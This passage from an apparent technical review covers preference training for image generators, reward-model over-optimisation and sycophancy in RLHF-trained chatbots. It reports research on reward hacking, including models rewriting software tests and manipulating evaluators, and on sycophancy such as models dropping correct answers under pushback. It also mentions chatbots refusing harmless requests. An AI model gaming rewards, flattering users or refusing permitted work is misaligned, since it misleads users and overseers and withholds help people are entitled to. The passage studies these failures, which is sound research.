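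The methods above are hard to apply to diffusion models. A text generator calculates the probability of its output as it writes, but a diffusion model could have reached the same finished image through countless sequences of noisier images. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the image's probability is a sum over all of these sequences.

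PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 are reward models trained on human preferences. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, an open dataset of users' choices between images made from the same prompt, and HPSv2 on a separate dataset, HPDv2. ImageReward scores an image on how well it fits the prompt, how good it looks and whether it is harmless. Such models typically convert the image and the prompt into two lists of numbers and score how well the lists match.

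People agree less about images than about chatbot answers. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPDv2, compared with 72.6% among InstructGPT's contractors. By the same calculation as for those contractors, no model without information about the individual rater could predict more than about 60–72% of the choices in HPDv2. The paper also reports that the image reward models have odd biases of their own. HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed ones.

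### Policy gradients for images

Researchers tune image generators in three main ways. The one closest to PPO treats each denoising step as a decision, like choosing a token, and rewards only the finished image. The probability of a single step is easy to calculate, so this method doesn't need the probability of the whole image.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to flow-matching models. These models normally have no randomness after the initial noise, so they can't explore alternatives during generation. *Flow-GRPO* added random noise at every step and corrected the direction of movement to preserve the overall distribution of images. Each step then follows a bell curve, which makes it possible to compute the probability ratios that GRPO needs. The KL penalty becomes a multiple of the squared difference between the directions that the new and reference models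 predict.

For each prompt, the program made 24 images and compared them using PickScore, the reward model. Training used 10 denoising steps instead of 40, which made it more than four times as fast. The images were blurry and had colour errors, but PickScore could still rank them.

The average PickScore on test prompts rose from 21.7 to 23.3. On another set of prompts, the ImageReward score rose from 0.87 to 1.28, so the gain was not specific to PickScore. But both scores are only predictions of human choices, and Liu and colleagues suggest that PickScore and their quality measures overlap.

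Later work has tried to make this training more efficient and better targeted. Standard GRPO gives every step the same advantage, including steps that contributed little to the image's success. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) instead optimizes groups of steps together. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses images from earlier versions of the generator and corrects for the current version's different probabilities of making them. Other methods described in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoid calculating probabilities, for example by training the generator to imitate its own images with more weight on the high-scoring ones.

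He et al. argue that a generator needs the KL penalty only where the reward is unreliable. They compare the main reward model's score for each image with those of two other reward models, and penalize only the images that the main model ranks unusually high. In their experiments, penalizing about 10% of the images was enough. The method works only if the reward models make different mistakes, but models trained on similar human choices may share some.

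### Back-propagating the reward

Unlike text, a generated image is a grid of continuous numbers, and the reward model is a neural network that takes this grid as input. A program can therefore work backwards from the score, through the reward model and the denoising steps, to calculate exactly how each of the generator's parameters affects the score. Training can then raise the score without trial and error. The reward has to be a smooth function of the image, however, so a simple count of objects won't work.

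Working back through every denoising step takes a lot of memory and can become unstable. The two best-known methods, ReFL and DRaFT, therefore train only on the last few steps, and the DRaFT paper reports instability beyond five steps. This restricts training to the stage that adds colour and texture.

Shen and colleagues, a Tencent-led team, found a way to train on earlier steps too. They add known noise to a finished image, so that a formula can recover most of the image without a long chain of predictions. Their full method, SRPO, also scores the image twice, once with a desired word such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an undesired word, and uses the difference as the reward. They compared it with other methods on FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, using HPSv2.1 as the reward model.

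| Method | Training cost (GPU-hours) | Reward score | Images that annotators rated excellent overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No tuning | – | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 16 | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 24 | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO (similar to Flow-GRPO) | 480 | 0.297 | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 5.3 | 0.289 | 29.4% |

DanceGRPO used 20 to 90 times as much compute as back-propagation. More surprisingly, the three standard methods raised the reward score without producing more images that the annotators considered excellent, while SRPO produced more of these images without raising the score. But the researchers were testing their own method, and they had aimed it at realism, one of the qualities the annotators judged. They also chose the word "realistic", so SRPO's success depended partly on their judgement of what the raters' choices had failed to capture.

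### Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO adapts DPO to images by using a substitute for the image's probability, which is hard to calculate. It adds noise to both images in a comparison, and both the generator and the reference model predict that noise. If the generator's prediction is more accurate than the reference model's, the method treats the generator as having made the image more probable. Training then rewards the generator for improving more on the chosen image than on the rejected one. Like DPO for text, this needs no reward model and no new samples, but Wu and colleagues point out that it optimizes only a bound on the real objective.

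They also argue that a generator learns little about what to avoid from a choice between two excellent images, and gets no good example to follow from a choice between two poor ones. Their alternative uses only highly ranked images as positive examples and new images from the current model as negative ones.

### Costs and fresh ratings

The methods differ in what they need and in how a developer can bring in new ratings as the generator changes.

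| Method | Models needed | Main cost | How new ratings take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Generator, reward model | n outputs for every answer shown | Retrain the reward model; the generator stays as it is |
| PPO | Generator, reference, reward and value models | Memory, and new outputs throughout training | Retrain the reward model, then continue training |
| GRPO | Generator, reference and reward models | A group of outputs for every prompt | As for PPO |
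| Back-propagated reward (images) | Generator and a differentiable reward model | Memory for the denoising steps | As for PPO |
| DPO and Diffusion-DPO | Generator and reference model | Collecting suitable comparisons | Continue training on the new comparisons |

PPO and GRPO score new outputs throughout training, but the scores come from a reward model trained on people's judgements of older outputs. DPO in its basic form uses neither new outputs nor new ratings. A developer can change this by generating new pairs with the current model and having raters or a reward model choose between them.

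Training on new outputs from the current model helps even without new human ratings. Liu and colleagues compared methods on PickScore and found that DPO did better when they refreshed its image pairs every 40 training steps than when all the pairs came from the original generator. Flow-GRPO did better than both. *DeepSeekMath* reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where training on correct answers from the original model at first worked about as well as training on correct answers from the current one, but fell behind as the two models diverged. Both experiments used automatic scoring, so they show that new outputs make a score easier to raise, which is useful only as long as the score is reliable.

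Developers can retrain the reward model during the generator's training to keep its scores trustworthy. *DeepSeekMath* describes a loop in which the generator's latest outputs become training data for the reward model, mixed with 10% of the older data. The new labels there came from checking answers, which is cheap. Human preferences would require paying for new ratings in every round.

The same loop replaces the reference model with the current generator at the start of each round, and He and colleagues also update theirs periodically. This lets training continue when the old reference model would hold it back, but it weakens the limit on how far the generator can move from its starting point. If the scores stay the same, two full rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.5. In the cough example, the second round would raise the probability of recommending a doctor from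 53% to 80%, even though the penalty is equally strong in each round.

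## Over-optimisation toward predicted preferences

A reward model's scores are most reliable for outputs like the ones that raters compared. Fine-tuning on these scores moves the generator towards other outputs, so the scores can become less reliable as training continues. Over-optimisation means training past the point where higher scores bring worse results.

Defining over-optimisation precisely requires two scores. The proxy reward is the score that training raises, usually the reward model's. The gold reward represents what the developer wants, such as the share of raters who would choose the output over a fixed alternative. Over-optimisation begins when the average gold reward starts to fall while the average proxy reward keeps rising.

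The proxy and gold rewards can diverge without over-optimisation. If the proxy reward rises by 3 and the gold reward by 1, the reward model is too optimistic, but the generator is still improving. In more severe cases, the gold reward can fall below its starting level. He et al. call a proxy reward hackable if a generator that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference model. Researchers often use "reward hacking" loosely for all of these failures.

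### Overfitting and bad targets

Lambert points out in *Over Optimization* that an over-optimised generator has become better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward no longer tracks the goal. An overfitted model, by contrast, has memorized its training examples and does worse at the same task on new ones. Testing a generator on new prompts with the same reward model therefore won't reveal over-optimisation, because the scores will be high there too.

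Over-optimisation also differs from faithfully pursuing a poor target, such as the soothing answer about the cough. If raters prefer that answer and their choices are the gold reward, more training raises the gold reward. The gold reward falls only if it measures something else, such as the patient's health. Whether a training run has gone too far therefore depends on the choice of gold reward. The experiments below mostly use the judgements the reward model was trained to predict as the gold reward.

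The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. In 2023, several chatbots refused harmless requests such as how to "kill" a Linux process, and many users blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert considers this inaccurate, because the balance between safety and other goals was set by the developers' guidelines for the training data. If the ratings favoured such refusals, training with a more accurate reward model would have produced more of them.

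The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, originally observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control.

### How a search finds the reward model's mistakes

Every reward model scores some outputs too high and others too low. A search for high scores tends to select the outputs scored too high, because the error raises their rank.

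Suppose the quality of a generator's drafts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors follow another of the same width, independent of quality. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts then has an average score of about 2.5, but only half of that is quality. With 64 drafts the score rises to 3.3 and the quality to 1.7. In general, the share of the score that reflects quality is

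variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They note that if all errors were of this kind, scores would be too high, but more selection would always improve quality. The gold reward can therefore fall only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring outputs.

For example, suppose a generator gives three types of answer. Plain answers make up 89% and are worth 0. Good answers make up 10% and are worth 1. The other 1% are faulty answers worth −1, but something in them makes the reward model score them 2, though it scores the other types correctly. The table shows what a user gets from best-of-n selection.

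| Drafts | Plain | Good | Faulty | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 63% | 33% | 4% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0% | 53% | 47% | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 1.92 | −0.85 |

The gold reward peaks at about 16 drafts and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. An accuracy test would barely reveal the flaw, because only about 2% of random pairs contain a faulty answer. Reinforcement learning can cause the same decline, because it makes the highest-scoring answers more likely.

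Faulty outputs can score highly for several reasons. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on comparisons in which the longer answer was better. It may keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any it was trained on. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may also learn to reward length itself, and the generator can then add words without adding information. Lambert mentions generators that repeat rare tokens because quirks in the reward model's training gave those tokens high scores.

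A capable generator might also manipulate its evaluator deliberately. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from the models they studied, and warned that their results might not hold once it happened. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists exploiting a judge's known biases and rewriting software tests among the ways models obtain rewards they haven't earned.

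### Early evidence from raters

Stiennon and colleagues observed the rise and fall with human raters in 2020. They tuned several summarisation models against an early version of their reward model, varying only the strength of the KL penalty, and had raters compare the results with summaries written by people. Light tuning improved the summaries. With heavier tuning, the raters' preference for the models' summaries fell further below the reward model's prediction, until higher predictions went with worse summaries.

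The same paper shows that a measure can become less useful because the generator has changed. ROUGE scores, which are based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary, matched raters' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models that had only imitated human writing. For summaries from the preference-trained model, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used their reward models.

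Their later reward models also had a weakness, undervaluing edits that made a summary shorter. When raters shortened a summary with small edits meant to improve it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model they tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A generator could therefore score higher by keeping words that people would rather cut.

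Anthropic tried a cheaper test in 2022. It split its comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and tuned a generator against only one of the reward models. According to Lambert, the gains stopped carrying over to the other reward model after about 150,000 training samples. This test catches mistakes that depend on which comparisons a reward model was trained on, but not a bias that all the raters share, because both reward models would learn it.

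### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Mapping the whole curve with human raters would be expensive. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 58% one with reasonable confidence takes about 5,000 comparisons for each version of the generator, and a curve has many points. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which served as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy. They could then use the gold model to score as many outputs as they liked.

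They measured how far the generator had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d).

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β the damage that builds up with distance. Their values depend on the method and the proxy reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

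The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 at a distance of 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or picking the best of about 150 drafts. At twice the peak distance, the gain falls back to zero.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β × ln d, which is zero at

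d = e^(α/β − 1),

where the gold reward is β × d. With α at 1 and β at 0.4, the peak comes at a distance of about 4.5, or 20 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.8. The gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Because β sits inside the exponent, small improvements in the proxy can have a large effect. Lowering β to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1.

In the experiments, α for reinforcement learning was nearly the same for every size of proxy reward model, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Larger proxies therefore allowed more optimization before the gold reward declined. More comparisons also helped, although proxies of any size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold reward, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

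Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it still fit when they checked it on up to 60,000. They tried only two sizes of generator, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both reached their peaks at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This was more surprising, because one might expect a larger generator to find the proxy's flaws sooner.

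KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

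### How much training a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one and test it. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, the largest gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

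√(the smaller of ln M and K).

The derivation assumes a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the answers is relevant. Two limits then apply.

1. The KL limit. Moving the average of a bell curve up by an amount g costs at least g²/(2σ²) nats. A budget of K nats therefore buys a gain of at most σ√(2K), however good the reward model is.
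2. The data limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. Even perfect knowledge of those answers would only allow the generator to pick the best relevant one. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 ln m) above the average, so the gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues also describe a way to choose the comparisons and build a reward model that comes within a factor of about 1.4 of this limit when both budgets are large. The same growth law holds with noisy labels, but the guaranteed gain is smaller.

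The data limit grows very slowly. Ignoring p, it changes as follows.

| Comparisons | Matching KL budget (ln M, in nats) | Data limit relative to 1,000 comparisons |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 1.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.41 |

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of only 1.4, and going from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it by less than 3%. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, which for best-of-n means ten times as many drafts. Extra comparisons can't raise the ceiling if K is below ln(pM), while if K is above it, letting the generator move further doesn't raise the ceiling either and risks over-optimisation. The formula describes only this ceiling, which levels off, whereas the reward from an actual proxy can fall.

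Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They had a 4-billion-parameter generator write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena's data, which gave 300,000 pairs for the gold model to label. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and used each proxy to select the best from varying numbers of them. They then recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

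For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The peak also grew slowly for the larger proxies, and when the researchers reweighted the answers by the exact KL-penalized solution instead of using best-of-n. It still grew slowly when they randomly flipped about a third of the labels, more often where the scores were close, though the square root of ln M then explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation.

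The evidence is therefore strong for slow growth but weaker for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted about as well, at 99.0%. Over the tested range, ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, so the two curves have nearly the same shape. The tests with larger proxies mostly favoured the square root. The fitted curves also include a free constant, so they don't directly confirm that squaring the amount of data multiplies the gain by 1.4.

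The experiment increased M by raising the number of prompts from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The recorded peaks are also optimistic, because the researchers used the gold reward to find the best number of drafts. A developer who can't see the gold reward might use too few or too many.

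In both this experiment and Gao and colleagues', the gold reward comes from a model that stands in for people. Unlike real raters, the model gives every proxy the same consistent standard to learn. Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences, and actually training generators, to future work. The curves therefore show how a proxy can fail when its target is consistent, and training on human ratings adds other ways to fail.

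### Over-optimisation under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still over-optimise, because training can push the generator's implied score too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured this for DPO and similar methods, using how often GPT-4 preferred the generator's answers to those in the dataset as the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

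The paper also tested whether correcting for length would help. The correction changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller generators, and those with a tighter KL limit, relied more on length. The KL limit, though meant as a safeguard, may therefore let a generator learn only the simplest features of the preferred answers. These results depend on GPT-4's judgement, which has its own stylistic biases.

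### What it looks like in images

Over-optimisation is often visible in generated images. He and colleagues describe generators that learn to produce extreme saturation or visual noise because a reward model scores them highly. They also show a generator tuned to make the text in its images legible. Asked for a storefront with a name on it, the generator wrote the name but surrounded it with a noisy, unrealistic picture and a blurred background. This reward measured legibility correctly but ignored the rest of the image.

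Over-optimisation can change an image's content or style. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that scores an image in the generator's compressed internal format. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against it while tracking PickScore, which wasn't used in training. Over 150 training steps, the reward and PickScore rose together. With much longer training, they saw objects that the prompt hadn't called for and a drift in style. They add that a reward model working in the compressed format may miss flaws in the finished pixels.

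In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked four scores while raising only one, which came from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches its caption. Of the other three, ICT also measures the match with the prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preferences more generally.

| Score | Agreement with people's choices | Change after 200 steps | Change after 300 steps | Change after 400 steps |
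|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP (the proxy reward) | 60.3% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The images matched their prompts better but scored worse on both measures of general preference, though the decline was barely noticeable for the first 200 steps. Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on which score is used as the gold reward. ICT predicts people's choices about as well as HP does, but it kept rising while HP fell, so a developer who tracked only CLIP and ICT would have seen no problem.

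Ba and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the assumption that every prompt can reach the same maximum score, when some prompts allow higher scores than others. Once a prompt's images are as good as they can be, further training can raise their score only through changes that don't improve them. Their method therefore sets a separate target for each prompt, based on the best combinations of scores the generator has achieved on it.

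### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual precaution is the KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold reward at any given distance stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the generator stop sooner, and the proxy reward overstated the gold reward by more than it did without one. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert disagrees, writing that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance.

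If Gao and colleagues are right, a KL penalty is a form of early stopping. It is still useful, because a generator that stops near the peak is better than one that passes it. But the penalty doesn't make the reward model more accurate, and choosing its strength requires knowing roughly where the peak is.

Kwa and colleagues also argued in 2024 that a KL penalty may not protect against heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose one output in a million is worthless but gets a score of 1,000, while typical scores are near zero. Raising the share of such outputs to 1% increases the KL divergence by only about 0.08 nats but raises the average proxy reward by 10, so even a fairly strong penalty would not prevent the change. Users get no better outputs, and 1% of the outputs are now worthless.

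If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-million score is only about 5. Making such outputs 1% of the total would add 0.05 to the average score, less than the KL penalty of 0.08 at β = 1, so the penalty works in this case. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold rewards rose substantially before they fell, so huge errors did not dominate training from the start. Such errors could still exist, because training may not have found the outputs that would trigger them. Capping the scores would limit the damage they could do.

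Developers can also base early stopping on direct evidence by pausing training, having raters compare the latest outputs with earlier ones, and returning to the best version. This works even if nobody knows why the reward model is wrong. But the comparisons can't reveal errors of judgment that the raters share, and confirming a small decline takes thousands of them. Ba and colleagues object that stopping early doesn't fix the cause. They also report that a badly damaged image generator is hard to repair, so they use a vision-language model to look for slight damage early. When it finds some, the system discards the unreliable reward model and resumes from an earlier version of the generator.

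### Fresh ratings

A more fundamental remedy is to collect new ratings of the current generator's outputs and retrain the reward model. If the generator has come to produce a kind of bad answer that the reward model scores too highly, raters will see it often enough to correct its score.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If the generator covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward is

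R = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k).

Each round covers only d/k, so it stays on the early part of the curve. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 in a single round. Covering the same distance in four rounds gives 4.3.

Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula can't keep holding as rounds get smaller and smaller, because it would then imply unlimited gains. New ratings also don't fix the ordinary noise captured by α, which affects every round. If raters like the faulty answers, asking them again will only confirm the high scores.

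### Several reward models and cautious objectives

Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores. In the table of faulty answers, one reward model gave a worthless answer a 2. If two others correctly gave it −1, the average would be 0, and a good answer with a score of 1 would rank above it. Another version subtracts a penalty when the reward models disagree. Both approaches fail if all the reward models make the same mistake.

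Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced the harm from over-optimisation, though according to the title of one, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". A newer comparison by Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is less encouraging. They tuned a generator with 0.5 billion parameters using several methods and recorded the highest gold reward each reached. The gold reward came from a larger reward model, which agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of comparisons.

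| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Average with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

Both ensembles reached lower peaks than plain PPO and GRPO. The worst-case reward method did even worse. It trains the generator using the set of scores least favourable to it within a certain distance of the reward model's. This can be too conservative, because it discourages the generator from relying on any single answer, including the best one.

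Wang and colleagues propose using regret instead, which is how far the generator might fall short of the best possible choice under the same set of scores. Suppose three answers score 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model's errors could total 2 points. The worst-case reward method assumes that the generator's most frequent answer is 2 points worse than it seems, so it splits the output equally between the top two. The regret method considers that a neglected answer might really be 2 points better, so it gives 75% to the top answer and 25% to the next. This hedges against error while still using the ranking.

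In training, the regret method allows for larger errors as the generator moves away from the reference model. It reached the highest peak, 1.43, but Wang and colleagues were testing their own method on a very small generator. They also used the gold reward model to estimate the proxy's typical error and tune some settings, for which a developer would need extra human ratings. The gold reward was again a model's score, so the result doesn't show that people would like the outputs better.

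The peaks also don't show how quickly each method's gold reward declines afterwards. If an ensemble's reward falls more slowly, it could be the safer choice for a developer who can't tell when to stop optimising, even with a lower peak.

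## When approval itself is the wrong target: sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of being accurate or giving good advice, as in the soothing answer about the six-week cough. Training can encourage it even when the reward model predicts ratings perfectly, because people sometimes prefer such answers.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports several forms of sycophancy in five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The models gave kinder feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to have written it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the models often repeated the mistake in their analysis, although they could identify the real poet when asked. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on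 98% of questions.

A chatbot can also flatter someone while contradicting them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". They call this social sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy. A classifier reading only the text could tell them apart 57.8% of the time, but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. A remedy for one mode may therefore not reduce the others.

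The argument that training on approval harms users through sycophancy has these premises:

1. Raters favour agreement, at least when the answers are otherwise close.
2. Training amplifies whatever the ratings favour.
3. Users are worse off with the answers that result.

### Do raters favour agreement?

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model using only these features predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthful answers.

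The researchers then tested answers to people who stated one of 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually strong because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 drafts. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

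Those crowd workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up. A persuasive argument may have fooled them, as it did the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, so their mistakes don't necessarily show that they liked agreement. Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that people do. In three experiments, 2,405 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot or imagined themselves in someone else's. They rated answers that took their side 9–15% higher in quality than answers that didn't.

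Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares a prompt's misconception will think the answer that agrees with it is correct. If so, thumbs-up buttons are especially risky, since the person who clicks has usually written the prompt. Including prompts from both sides of a political issue wouldn't cancel the bias, because the bias favours whatever each user already believes.

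Shapira and colleagues also worked out when such a bias reaches the reward model. For a prompt containing a false belief, they compare each answer that agrees with the belief against each answer that corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average score whenever their average log-odds of winning are above zero. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still get the lower average score. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine mediocre corrections 60% of the time but beats an excellent tenth only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the corrections score higher on average.

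### Does training amplify agreement?

The exact solution for a generator trained with a KL penalty shows how a slight preference can grow. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with them over a correction 60% of the time, and the reference model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5, which raises the rate to 39%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the rate to 96%.

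The same formula can remove sycophancy. If raters choose the agreeing answer only 40% of the time, the rate at which the model gives that answer falls to 22% at β = 1 and below 1% at β = 0.1.

The same reward model can also reduce sycophancy under light training and increase it under stronger training. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. At β = 1, agreement becomes slightly less common. At β = 0.5, where training is stronger, the few top-scoring answers dominate, and the odds of agreeing rise about thirtyfold. A developer who tested only light training would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

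Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, best-of-n selection from more drafts increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This may be why Sharma and colleagues had seen mixed effects from Claude 2's reward model. Some forms of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning, while best-of-n selection from an earlier model's drafts reduced others.

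Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models were on average already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, the biggest rise in echoing users' opinions (11.7 points) came later, during training on checkable rewards.

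Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in the same model. They asked OLMo 3 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then had a simulated user object to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. In Yang and colleagues' most similar test, where the objections also included reasons and citations, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The apparent effect of preference training therefore depends heavily on the test.

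The comparisons that caused this rise contained no obvious flattery. In about half of them, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model, because the large model usually writes better answers. The large model also gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. The scores that best explain such labels reward anything the large model is more likely to write than the small one, so DPO can pass on the large model's habits even when the training examples don't show them. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the switching rate was 35%. It fell to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

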